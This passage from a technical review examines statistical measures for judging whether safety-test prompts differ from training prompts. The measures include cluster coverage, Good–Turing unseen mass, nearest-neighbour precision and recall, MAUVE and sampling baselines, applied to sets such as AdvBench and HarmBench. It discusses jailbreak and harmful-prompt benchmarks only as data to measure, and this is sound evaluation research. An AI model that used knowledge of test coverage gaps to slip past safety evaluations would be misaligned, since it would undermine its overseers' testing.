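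With a minimum count of 1, one stray training prompt can make a cluster qualify as occupied. In a study of document search tests, *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) treated five queries as enough to measure performance in a cluster. Any fixed minimum creates a sharp cutoff, such as between four prompts and five. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, soften the cutoff with a penalty that is greatest for an empty group and shrinks as the count approaches the minimum. Their groups are labelled categories, but the same penalty would work for clusters.

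### Gaps that arise by chance

A finite training set misses some rare kinds of prompt even when the held-out set has the same source. If a cluster holds a share q of the distribution, the probability that m independent training prompts all miss it is (1 − q)ᵐ. For a cluster holding 0.2% and 1,000 training prompts, this is

0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

If the distribution had 50 such clusters, 1,000 training prompts would miss about seven of them on average. With 5,000 training prompts, the probability of missing a given cluster is about 0.00005.

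Raising the minimum count makes gaps that arise by chance more common. With 1,000 training prompts, a cluster that accounts for 0.2% of prompts gets two on average and has about a 95% chance of getting fewer than five. With 5,000 prompts, the average is ten and the chance falls to about 3%. Near-copies in the training set make gaps more likely because the set contains fewer independent prompts. As with the other measures, holding back 500 training prompts at a time gives the sampling baseline.

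Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953, provides another check. It estimates the unseen mass, the probability that the next prompt from the same source will fall in a cluster with no training prompts so far:

unseen mass ≈ f₁ / m

Here f₁ is the number of clusters that contain exactly one training prompt. To see why the formula works, we can remove each training prompt in turn. Its cluster becomes empty only if the prompt was alone there, which happens f₁ times out of m.

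For this calculation, the analyst clusters the training and held-out prompts together. If 30 clusters each contain exactly one of the 5,000 training prompts, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 30/5,000, or 0.6%. This is the share of new prompts from the training source that would be expected to fall in clusters with no training prompts. If 5% of the held-out prompts fall in such clusters, chance gaps in the training sample explain only a small part of that 5%. The Good–Turing estimate can't be used to predict the share of prompts that are of a new kind, because it assumes that future prompts will come from the training source.

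*UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an extended version to choose in-context examples, which are worked examples placed in a prompt to show a model how to do a task. It embeds candidate examples with the model that will do the task, recodes each embedding as a combination of learned patterns, and clusters the codes with DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions. UCS then makes each remaining isolated point its own cluster.

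UCS then estimates how many new clusters would appear in t times as many further draws. If f₂ clusters contain two examples, f₃ contain three and so on, the classical estimate is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

Suppose f₁ = 30, f₂ = 12, f₃ = 5 and no cluster contains more than three prompts. With t = 1, the estimate is 30 − 12 + 5 = 23 new clusters. With t = 4, the terms are 120, −192 and 320, so a small error in one count can change the estimate greatly. UCS reduces the weight of later terms and, by default, stops after the twentieth.

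On three collections of short user requests, adding UCS to existing selection methods raised accuracy by 0 to 6.2 percentage points. The estimate of unseen clusters did not always improve accuracy. With a small Llama model on one collection, the full method reached 57.1%, compared with 54.3% for a version that counted only the clusters already seen. On another collection, both versions reached 74.6%.

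UCS found clusters of very uneven size. In a pool of 10,003 banking queries, one cluster held 8,970 and many others held only one. If safety prompts clustered in this way, the measure would miss a small group of novel prompts inside the largest cluster, and the single-prompt clusters would inflate the unreached share when it is counted by cluster.

### Nearest-neighbour precision and recall

Nearest-neighbour measures replace clusters with a sphere around each individual point. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues developed theirs for image generators, but it also works for prompts if the training set takes the place of the real images and the held-out set takes the place of the generated ones. The radius of each sphere is the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Precision and recall are then

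precision = share of held-out prompts inside at least one training sphere

recall = share of training prompts inside at least one held-out sphere

One minus precision is the share of the held-out set that the training set does not reach. Low recall means that the held-out set leaves part of the training set untested. Precision and recall therefore measure the two directions of mismatch separately. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3 and 50,000 images per set.

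Precision and recall do not reach 1 even when both sets come from the same distribution. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67 for two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian. At that rate, about a third of held-out prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training prompts would be counted as new.

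Outliers cause the opposite problem. An isolated training prompt has a large sphere because its neighbours are far away, so novel prompts inside that sphere count as familiar. In image tests, Naeem and colleagues gradually added outliers to the generated set, and recall rose by more than 11% on one dataset and 15% on another.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recognised the same danger when scoring single images, so they first discard the half of the spheres with the largest radii. For each remaining sphere, they divide the radius by the distance from the sphere's centre to the image. The largest result is the image's realism score, and a score of at least 1 means the image lies inside one of the remaining spheres. A tester could use the same score to rank held-out prompts from least to most familiar.

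Duplicates in the training set also shrink the radius, so the most heavily repeated requests can have the smallest spheres. With k = 3, the sphere around a training prompt that has three near-copies reaches only as far as the third copy. If that distance is 0.02, a held-out paraphrase 0.10 away falls outside the sphere, even though the training set contains the request four times.

Duplicates have a second effect when they replace distinct prompts. The remaining distinct prompts are farther apart, so their spheres grow and may cover novel prompts. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw a sign of this when they replaced a random part of a generator's output with copies of one average image. Recall rose slightly, even though the output had become less varied. Removing near-copies before computing the radii avoids both distortions.

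### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed two alternatives, density and coverage. Density is the average number of training spheres that contain each held-out prompt, divided by k. Coverage is the share of training prompts whose spheres contain at least one held-out prompt.

Density has an expected value of 1 when both sets share a source. In the mixed set, the novel prompts would score 0 and the average would fall to about 0.95. But a prompt in a crowded region can score well above 1 and offset a novel prompt's 0. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give an example in which two good samples score 1.5 each and a bad one scores 0, so the average is still 1. They cap each sample's score at 1, which lowers the average to two-thirds. They also limit every radius to the median so that outliers can't have very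 large spheres. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) found that density was badly biased and variable with 10,000 samples or fewer, so a drop of 0.05 would be hard to detect with 500 prompts.

Coverage has a more useful property. If N points have spheres and M points come from the other set, the expected coverage of two independent samples from one source is

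1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)]

When both sets come from the same distribution, the expected coverage doesn't depend on the distribution's shape or number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues used the formula for expected coverage to choose k = 5 nearest neighbors, which gives about 97% for two sets of 10,000.

With 5,000 training prompts and 500 held-out prompts, the expected coverage is about 38%, because 500 prompts are too few to land in most of the spheres around the training prompts. A safety tester should therefore draw the spheres around the held-out prompts instead, which raises the expected coverage to over 99.99% (N = 500, M = 5,000). For the mixed set, coverage would fall to about 95%, and the missing 5% would be the novel tail. The shifted set would keep almost full coverage if the shift was small compared with the size of the spheres.

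This version works only if the novel prompts form groups of at least six, so that each one's five nearest held-out neighbours are also novel and its sphere contains no training prompts. The sphere around an isolated novel prompt is large enough to include training prompts, so the prompt counts as covered. Near-copies in the held-out set can again look novel when they aren't, because their spheres are too small to include any training prompts.

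In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of measures of this kind, including both original pairs, on artificial data with known answers. Every measure failed many of the checks. Real data can combine several of the problems that the researchers tested separately, so an analyst should first try any of these measures on a set with a known tail.

### Recovering the tail share from a threshold

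A simpler approach is to set one distance threshold and correct for familiar prompts that exceed it. As with transport costs, held-back training prompts can supply the threshold, which here is the nearest-neighbour distance that 5% of them exceed. Any held-out prompt beyond the threshold gets a flag. If every novel prompt exceeds it, the flagged share of the mixed set is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100% = 4.75% + 5% = 9.75%

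Writing F for the flagged share and α for the rate among familiar prompts, the tail share is

ε = (F − α) / (1 − α) = (0.0975 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.05

The correction recovers the true 5%. With 500 held-out prompts, this estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point from chance variation in the number of familiar prompts flagged, and uncertainty about the threshold adds to it. A 1% tail would be too small to detect reliably with that much error. If familiar prompts were flagged 32% of the time, as the precision of 0.68 implies, the standard error would be about three points.

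If only half of the novel prompts exceeded the threshold, the flagged share would be 7.25% and the estimated tail 2.4%. The estimate is therefore too low when the novel prompts are only moderately far away.

The formula can also indicate a tail that doesn't exist. A general shift could raise the flagged share to 9.75%, and the formula would again return 5%. Stricter thresholds distinguish a general shift from a real tail. The table assumes that familiar prompts' distances follow a normal distribution and that the shift adds the same amount to every distance.

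| Familiar prompts flagged | Mixed set flagged | Estimated tail | Shifted set flagged | Estimated tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 5% | 9.75% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 5% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

As the threshold becomes stricter, the estimate for the shifted set falls towards zero, while the estimate for the mixed set stays at 5% until the threshold is so strict that it excludes novel prompts too. A stricter threshold also makes the estimate more precise because it produces fewer false flags, but setting a threshold of 0.1% requires thousands of training distances.

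Salvy and colleagues calibrate their scores similarly. A score of 0.95 means that the set performs as well as a mixture of 95% good samples and 5% bad ones. They caution that this does not show that the set is such a mixture.

### Recent uses and what they cluster

Coverage measures were applied to both search tests and safety tests in 2026. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters to judge whether a set of harmful prompts tests a model broadly. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses nearest-neighbour statistics to screen individual prompts. These two methods, UCS and the search study all start from different representations.

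| Method | Representation | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Recoded embeddings from the model that will do the task | DBSCAN clusters |
| Klearman and colleagues | Embeddings of names and concepts extracted from documents | Communities in a similarity graph |
| Wei and colleagues | Middle-layer activations of the model under test, reduced to 64 dimensions | 32 k-means clusters |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Prompt embeddings from three separate text encoders | None |

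Klearman and colleagues call their method semantic stratification. A language model extracts names, concepts and technical terms from each document, along with short descriptions. The method embeds these entities, links similar ones, and uses a community-detection algorithm to find groups with many internal links. It then checks which groups the test queries reach. This is the reverse of the unoccupied share, because the groups come from the reference documents and the gaps are subjects the test leaves out.

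The original queries missed 182 clusters in a medical collection, 232 in a financial one and 69 in a scientific one. Newly generated queries reduced these counts to 36, 0 and 2. An appendix gives 42 instead of 182 for the medical collection, possibly because it uses a different rule for matching queries to clusters, which would mean that the count depends heavily on the rule.

In the medical collection, search also tended to perform worse in clusters with few queries. When the researchers varied the number of clusters from 155 to 669, the spread of scores within clusters stayed similar. They did not report how the number of clusters without queries changed, so this test doesn't settle the choice of K.

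The same study shows why weighting matters. The researchers compared two embedding models by resampling the medical queries 1,000 times. One model won in 32.2% of the resamples when every query counted equally and in 63.3% when every cluster did. Both weightings are valid, but they measure different things, as do the two unoccupied shares.

RACC starts with 100 harmful calibration prompts. It records the tested model's internal activations on them, finds the 64 directions with the most variation, and sorts the prompts into 32 clusters. Its cluster coverage is the fraction of these clusters that are nearest to at least one test prompt. This measure has no distance limit, so a test prompt unlike any calibration prompt still counts towards whichever cluster is nearest. A separate boundary measure counts the clusters that have at least one test prompt beyond a set distance from their centre,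 so it can respond to unusual prompts.

On one safety benchmark, adding more harmful prompts raised cluster coverage by an average of 6.0%, and adding successful jailbreaks raised it by 7.3%. Rewordings of existing prompts added 0.35%, and harmless prompts added nothing. On a second benchmark, ordinary harmful prompts raised coverage by 13.2% and jailbreaks by 26.8%. These results suggest that repetition has little effect on the measure. They are weaker evidence that irrelevant prompts have no effect. Without a radius, a harmless prompt still counts towards a cluster, and the original test prompts had already reached 83% of the clusters on average, so the harmless prompts may have added nothing because they fell in clusters that were already covered.

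A tester could adapt RACC to measure the unoccupied share by using the held-out prompts for calibration and the training prompts as the test set. This would require access to the model's activations and, for the reason given earlier, a radius.

Trust the Typical compares each incoming prompt with about 40,000 safe prompts. For each of three encoders, it computes single-prompt versions of precision, recall, density and coverage, giving 12 numbers per prompt. It then learns which combinations are normal for safe prompts and flags prompts with unusual ones. Learning the normal values from data accounts for the sampling baseline, so familiar prompts don't need a precision near 1. It also splits the safe prompts in half and compares one half with the other, because a prompt compared with a set that contains it would look too familiar.

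When set to catch 95% of the harmful examples in two collections of offensive posts, one version of the method wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of safe prompts, while the best competing method flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. The safe test prompts came from the same collections as the reference prompts, but the harmful examples came from other datasets, so the method may have partly detected a change of source rather than harm, as Fomin's classifiers did. Detecting a change of source is still useful to a tester looking for prompts unlike the training set, but the result doesn't show that the flagged prompts are the ones a model would handle badly.

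## Controlled tests of the measures on mixed text collections

In a controlled test, researchers build text collections whose differences they know in advance, then check whether each measure responds as it should. The main such test for text, from 2022, used customer requests and general questions instead of safety prompts, but it covered most of the measures discussed so far. Later studies examined other factors that can change the results, including text length and the choice of encoder.

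### Known-similarity corpora

Kour and colleagues used known-similarity corpora, a method Adam Kilgarriff proposed in 2001. It blends two text sources, A and B, into a series of mixtures. The first mixture comes entirely from A and the last entirely from B, and the share of B rises in equal steps. The researchers made series of 7 and 12 mixtures, with 100 texts in each mixture. In the longer series, the number of texts from B rises from 0 to 100 in steps of about 9.

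The design implies an order for some of the distances between mixtures, although nobody knows the true distances. Mixtures 2 and 3 both lie between mixtures 1 and 4, so 2 and 3 should be closer to each other than 1 and 4 are. A measure's accuracy is the share of such comparisons it gets right, and guessing would score about 50%.

The first pair of sources was CLINC150 (requests from ten domains) and Banking77 (online banking queries). The second was ATIS (requests to a flight booking system) and a set of questions from Yahoo. The table gives accuracies averaged over five repetitions. MAUVE, which the next part explains, compares how two sets are spread over shared clusters. The classifier measure is the accuracy of a model trained to tell the two sets apart.

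| Measure | CLINC150 and Banking77, 7 mixtures | 12 mixtures | ATIS and Yahoo, 7 mixtures | 12 mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 97.6% | 88.8% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Fréchet distance | 94.9% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 90.4% |
| Density and coverage | 95.8% | 86.3% | 77.3% | 60.1% |
| Precision and recall | 82.0% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 46.7% |
| Classifier | 78.9% | 70.1% | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| Word counts | 94.5% | 85.2% | 95.3% | 93.5% |

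MAUVE had the highest accuracy in every column. Density and coverage came second on the first pair with 12 mixtures but were little better than chance on the second pair, so a measure that works on one pair of sources can fail on another. One possible cause is that the Yahoo questions are so varied that their nearest neighbours are far away, which would make their spheres large enough to contain unrelated texts.

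Comparing word counts, which needs no embeddings, came second on ATIS and Yahoo with 12 mixtures. This test was easy because the flight bookings in ATIS and the general questions in Yahoo use very different words. New kinds of harmful request may use much the same words as old ones, so the measures would probably be less accurate on safety prompts.

The researchers also combined density with coverage, and precision with recall, by taking the harmonic mean of each pair. The results therefore don't show how well a one-directional measure would have done on its own.

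The mixtures were far smaller than the roughly 1,000 texts at which most of the measures' values become stable, but the measures could still rank many distances correctly, because ranking doesn't require accurate values. To study set size directly, Kour and colleagues compared equal sets of 50 to 2,850 texts, then unequal sets totalling 2,900. They took the distance between sets of 3,000 as the correct value. The table gives the average error for the first and second pair of sources. MAUVE is normally a similarity score, so the researchers subtracted it from 1 to get a distance.

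| Measure | Error with equal sets | Error with unequal sets | Effect of unequal sizes on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 2%, 0.1% | 6%, 1% | Too low |
| Fréchet distance | 18%, 8% | 12%, 10% | Too high |
| Density and coverage | 17%, 1% | 19%, 1% | Approaches the correct value as the reference set grows |
| Precision and recall | 9%, 11% | 7%, 10% | Moves away from the correct value as the reference set grows |
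| Classifier | 3%, 1% | 8%, 1% | Too low |

With 5,000 training prompts and 500 held-out prompts, a Fréchet distance would tend to be too high and a MAUVE distance too low. MAUVE's small errors probably understate how much sample size affects it, because its distance cannot exceed 1 and two unrelated sources are likely to be near that limit at any sample size. Later studies of more similar sets found much larger effects of sample size.

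The experiment provides limited evidence about a small novel tail. The smallest difference between two mixtures is 1/11, or about 9 percentage points, so the running example's 5% tail falls between the first two mixtures. The researchers considered more than about 15 mixtures impractical because the number of comparisons grows quickly as mixtures are added. They also varied only the proportions of the two sources and did not build a set in which every text differed slightly by a known amount. The accuracies therefore don't show whether any measure can distinguish a mixed set from a shifted one.

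Another of their experiments was closer to the shifted set. They fine-tuned a language model on banking queries or news headlines over many rounds and generated about 1,000 texts with it after each round. Even after many rounds, the Fréchet distance and the average nearest-neighbour distance still separated generated text from real text. The true distances were unknown, so the researchers could check only whether the measured distances fell as training went on.

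### MAUVE and a separate 5% tail

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. For two prompt sets, the calculation has five steps.

1. Embed both sets, pool the embeddings, and sort them into K clusters with k-means.
2. For each set, find the share of its prompts in each cluster. This gives two histograms, p for the training set and q for the held-out set.
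3. Form blends of the two histograms, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each histogram from each blend, for example KL(p‖r) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/rⱼ).
5. Plot exp(−c · KL(q‖r)) against exp(−c · KL(p‖r)) for all the blends, and take the area under the curve.

The score is 1 when the histograms are identical and close to 0 when the sets share no clusters. The constant c controls how quickly the score falls. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) lists typical settings: 1,000 texts per set, 100 clusters and c = 5. Blending the histograms avoids the infinite values that the plain divergence between p and q can take when one set has prompts in a cluster and the other has none.

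Suppose the mixed set's 25 novel prompts have clusters to themselves and the other 475 are spread over the familiar clusters exactly as the training prompts are. We can merge the familiar clusters into one and the novel clusters into another without changing the result. The histograms become p = (1, 0) for the training set and q = (0.95, 0.05) for the mixed set.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a simpler summary of the same histograms. It averages their divergences from the even blend, here (0.975, 0.025). With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1 bit:

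½ log₂(1/0.975) + ½ [0.95 log₂(0.95/0.975) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.025)] ≈ 0.018 + 0.007 = 0.025

A completely separate 5% tail therefore gives a divergence of only about 0.025 bits out of a possible 1. For a small tail share ε, the divergence is about ε/2, so it falls in proportion to the tail share, as W₁ does. The MAUVE score for the same histograms, with c = 5, is about 0.97, and a 1% tail would give 0.999. Once the novel prompts have their own clusters, moving them further away changes neither measure. If k-means groups them with familiar prompts instead, they may have almost no effect.

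The divergence is also about 0.025 bits when the training prompts are half fraud and half weapons and the test prompts are 68% fraud and 32% weapons, even though the test contains no unfamiliar prompts.

A small value can still be detectable. Two random samples of n and m independent prompts from one source have an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of roughly

(K − 1)(1/n + 1/m) / (8 ln 2)

as long as no cluster is very small. For 500 and 5,000 prompts in 50 clusters this is 0.019 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.004. A 5% tail would raise the average to about 0.044, well outside the range of chance. An analyst who compared the result with the maximum of 1 would dismiss it, while one who compared it with the sampling baseline would not.

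In *GEMCo*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare real counselling emails with written and role-played ones. They also warn that common categories dominate the result, so they do not claim that the two collections match on rare categories.

### Moving a few texts and rewording all of them

Ackerman, Kour and Farchi (2023), in *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are*, tested a case closer to a novel tail. They generated 300 artificial points in three clusters and made a second set by shifting each point slightly at random. They then moved one compact group, 10% of the second set, steadily away from its cluster.

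The average nearest-neighbour distance rose steadily as the group moved. Precision, recall, density and coverage responded early with two neighbours and later with 15. The Fréchet distance rose slowly at first, which fits the earlier algebra, where a tail adds little to the spread in directions in which the other points already vary. However, the points had at most six dimensions, far fewer than text embeddings.

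The second experiment used 50 pairs of Quora questions that human annotators had judged to be paraphrases. The researchers treated the two wordings as two sources and mixed them in steps of 1/15, or about 7%. At the ends of the series, one set had every question in its first wording and the other had every question in its second, so the two sets covered the same 50 questions in slightly different words.

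Most measures gave these two sets a low distance, lower than for many pairs of intermediate mixtures. The intermediate mixtures were random selections, so one might include both versions of a question and neither version of another. The average nearest-neighbour distance instead tended to be highest for the fully reworded sets. Intermediate mixtures often shared identical texts, which have a nearest-neighbour distance of zero, while the fully reworded sets shared none.

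The average nearest-neighbour distance therefore responded to many small changes that barely affected most other measures. The running example's shifted set is a harder case because rewriting every prompt in formal English could move them all in the same direction. Paraphrasing moves texts in different directions, so much of the movement cancels out when their positions are averaged.

In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) introduced a distance that represents each text by the hidden states of all its tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and compares sets with a form of sliced optimal transport. To test it, they started with a mixture of world and sports news. The distance rose when they removed sports articles and also when they added articles on two new topics.

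### Detection when only some items change

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, varied the fraction of altered images directly. The MMD results in the earlier section come from one of its tests, but a simpler test did better in most cases. It ran each image through a classifier and compared the distribution of each class's predicted probability in the two samples, correcting for testing several classes at once. The table shows how often this test detected a change, averaged over many kinds of alteration.

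| Images in the test sample | 10% altered | 50% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| 500 | 44% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% |

Unaltered images in a sample make a change harder to detect. The test detected the change less often in a sample of 10,000 images with 10% altered than in a sample of 500 that were all altered, even though the larger sample contained 1,000 altered images. With 500 images, the test detected 36% of small changes and 92% of large ones, averaged over the three fractions of altered images. A positive result could therefore come from a large change to a few images or a smaller change to all of them.

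Some detectable differences were harmless. When Rabanser and colleagues divided photographs of objects by viewing angle, the tests easily detected the difference between the two halves, but an image classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers usually treat the two sets as a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Safety test prompts could likewise differ from the training prompts in a consistent but unimportant way.

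### Length, truncation and the choice of encoder

Text length can greatly affect MAUVE scores. Steigerwald and colleagues divided the messages from 124 real counselling conversations at the median length. The MAUVE score between the short and long halves was 0.060, while random halves of the same conversations averaged 0.940. Short and long messages may also differ in content, but both halves came from the same counselling service, and the score was almost as low as for unrelated texts.

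Harmful requests wrapped in role-play are usually longer than direct ones, so a distance between the two kinds partly measures length. An analyst can check for this by drawing a comparison sample with the same lengths as the held-out prompts. Steigerwald and colleagues did so for one of their role-played collections, which had a MAUVE score of 0.195 against the real messages. After they matched the lengths, the score was 0.196, so length did not explain the difference between that collection and the real messages.

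Encoders also cut off long inputs. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) lists the default limits of five popular encoders. Three use only the first 256 tokens, one the first 128 and one the first 75. If a prompt sets up a story for 300 tokens and then makes a harmful request, none of these encoders would process the request. Two prompts with the same story but different requests would therefore have identical embeddings.

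Hu and colleagues also scored one synthetic dataset with several encoders. The weaker ones, including the widely used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gave higher MAUVE scores than a stronger one. A weak encoder can therefore make two sets look more alike than they are. Kour and colleagues used only one encoder and listed this as a limitation, so their ranking of the measures might change with a different encoder.

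Even an encoder that reads the whole prompt may give some parts too little weight. A common text embedding is a language model's hidden state at the last token. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts, MAUVE scores based on this state barely changed. This matters for role-play prompts, which often put their unusual material at the beginning. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens reduces this problem, but the resulting MAUVE score was already near zero when 10% of the tokens were meaningless insertions, so it couldn't distinguish moderate from severe damage.

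*Open CDLM* (2026) reports that the same group of texts scored 0.43 with averaged states and 0.96 with last-token states. The group was chosen using averaged states, which exaggerates this large gap.

### Clusters, sample size and repeated texts

MAUVE also depends on the number of clusters. *Open CDLM* compares a set of 512 ordinary real texts with a set of 64 texts repeated until there are 512, at three settings.

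| Clusters | Ordinary real text | 64 texts, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.995 | 0.680 |
| 32 | 0.984 | 0.204 |
| 64 | 0.931 | 0.018 |

The repeated texts still look fairly similar to the reference set with 16 clusters, but completely different with 64. A safety test with many near-copies, such as AdvBench, could also have a very low MAUVE score even if every request in it were familiar, because its prompts would fall into only a few clusters.

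Studies disagree about how sample size affects MAUVE. Steigerwald and colleagues found that the score rises with more samples, but in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), all the text generators scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024. The number of clusters probably explains the disagreement. Steigerwald and colleagues always used 25 clusters, so larger samples made the histograms less noisy and more alike. Many other researchers set the number of clusters to a tenth of the sample size, so larger samples also produce finer clusters, which reveal more differences. Kornhardt and colleagues used that rule and found that one text generator's score still hadn't stabilised at 5,000 samples.

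*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* points out that MAUVE can rank datasets reliably even though its absolute values vary. This helps a developer choose between several held-out sets measured in exactly the same way, but not compare a published score of 0.9 with another paper's 0.8.

### Sampling baselines and repeated measurement

A sampling baseline accounts for many of these effects if the analyst computes it with the same encoder, settings and set sizes as the real comparison. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide to privacy-protecting synthetic data, notes that two samples from one source need not have a MAUVE score of 1. It recommends repeating the measurement on random samples of a fixed size and reporting the mean and standard error.

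Kornhardt and colleagues include a baseline in their main results. Two samples of real web text had a SOL distance of about 2.1, which readers need to know to judge the distance of 22.2 between real text and text from an ordinary language model.

The random sets used for a baseline need to be the same sizes as the sets being compared. Steigerwald and colleagues first set their baseline by splitting 124 real conversations into random halves 1,000 times. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the halves, based on nine categories of counsellor behaviour, averaged 0.0016. Their collection of 86 written and role-played conversations was 0.0035 from the real ones, which was higher than 96% of the random splits and so only just outside the normal range. But halves of 62 conversations are noisier than sets of 86 and 124. When they drew random sets of 86 and 124 instead, the baseline fell to 0.0009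 and 95% of the values were below 0.0020, so the difference of 0.0035 was clearly more than chance.

Splitting the running example's training set in half would cause the opposite error. Halves of 2,500 prompts each are much less noisy than sets of 500 and 4,500, so the Jensen–Shannon baseline would be only about a third as high as it should be, and sampling error could look like a real difference. A better baseline is the one described for the Fréchet distance, which compares 500 random training prompts with the other 4,500. The full procedure has four steps.

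1. Choose the encoder, the measure and all its settings before looking at any results.
2. Compute that baseline from 1,000 random draws, keeping families of near-copies together.
3. Measure the distance from the 500 held-out prompts to random sets of 4,500 training prompts, and average the results.
4. Report that average together with the baseline's mean and the percentage of baseline values below it.

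Steigerwald and colleagues likewise split their data by conversation, because passages from one conversation resemble each other. They reported percentiles instead of standard deviations because the baseline was skewed.

Redrawing the training prompts in step 3 shows only how much the result depends on the choice of training sample. The result also depends on which test prompts the testers collected. Another 500 prompts from the same mixed source would probably include a different number of novel ones, which would change the distance.

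The same procedure can test whether a measure can detect a 5% tail. In each draw, the analyst replaces 25 of the 500 reserved prompts with prompts from a source known to be different, then measures the distance again. If the new values overlap heavily with the baseline, a low distance for the real held-out set is no evidence that it lacks a tail of that kind. Rewording all 500 reserved prompts instead gives the corresponding values for a shifted set. With 500 prompts per set, the analyst can also vary the tail in steps of 1%, finer than the 9% steps in the 2022 experiment.

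## Distances measured between published safety prompt sets

Developers almost never publish the distance between a safety training set and its tests, or the unoccupied share. The published evidence is less direct. One study measures how far two safety tests are from each other and from ordinary user queries, another sorts five safety collections into shared clusters, and several audits count the test prompts that also appear in training data.

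### AdvBench, HarmBench and ordinary user queries

Kaur made the most direct measurement, using AdvBench's 520 prompts, HarmBench's 400 text prompts and 9,089 user queries. The queries were a random sample of opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, without duplicates.

Kaur represented every prompt both as TF-IDF weights and as a 384-number embedding from MiniLM. TF-IDF gives each term a weight that rises with its frequency in the prompt and falls with its frequency in the whole collection, so it mainly compares wording. The two representations gave very similar averages.

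| Average similarity | TF-IDF | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Kaur then calculated sliced Wasserstein distances using 500 random directions, and MMDs using a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic. The distances ranged from 0.014 to 0.022 between benchmarks, and from 0.014 to 0.020 between benchmarks and user queries. The paper gives only these ranges and does not report which measure or representation produced each value.

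Benchmark prompts are over three times as similar to one another as to user queries, yet the two benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the queries. This is probably because the distance between two sets also depends on how varied each set is. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two sets' centres, like the squared MMD, is the sum of the average similarities within each set minus twice the average similarity between the sets.

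Kaur doesn't report how similar user queries are to one another. If that figure is 0.055, the same as the similarity between a benchmark and the queries, the squared distance between the two is 0.19 + 0.055 − 0.11 = 0.135. Two benchmarks that each have an internal similarity of 0.19 would be the same distance apart if the similarity between them were about 0.12, roughly twice their similarity to user queries.

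Under the approximation from the transport section, a squared gap of 0.135 between centres in 384 dimensions gives a sliced distance of √(0.135/384) ≈ 0.019, which is within both ranges. The published values are therefore probably sliced Wasserstein distances on the MiniLM embeddings. They look small mainly because slicing divides the gap between centres by the square root of the number of dimensions, here nearly 20. Before slicing, the gap is about 0.37, compared with 1.41 for two prompts whose embeddings are at right angles.

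Kaur does not report a sampling baseline, but we can estimate one. If the projections are roughly Gaussian and the prompts are independent, two random samples of 520 and 400 prompts from the same source would be about 0.004 apart on average, and samples of 520 and 9,089 would be about 0.003 apart. The measured distances are several times larger, so the sets almost certainly differ.

These distances are also too large to come from a few prompts. A sliced distance of order 1 is proportional to the share of prompts in the tail, so a 5% tail at right angles to everything else would add only about 0.003. About a quarter of the set would have to be that far away to produce a distance of 0.014.

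A quarter of HarmBench's text prompts, 100 in all, ask for copyrighted text, and AdvBench has few such requests. These prompts could account for a large part of the distance between the benchmarks, but so could a general difference in wording or a different mix of crimes. Recomputing the distance without the copyright prompts would help separate these explanations.

Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region of adversarial prompts. The high internal similarity supports the claim that the region is narrow, but the distances are weaker evidence of redundancy, since two redundant benchmarks should be closer to each other than to ordinary chat.

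The user sample limits the comparison too. Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, so a safety test could be far from it but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. The study also includes no training set, so its distances measure how well the tests represent users, not how unfamiliar the tests are to a model.

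### Prompt families and a 25-prompt tail

The estimated baseline assumes independent prompts, which is a poor assumption for AdvBench because it contains many near-copies. Under Kaur's correction for prompt families, 500 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, have an effective sample size of about 147.

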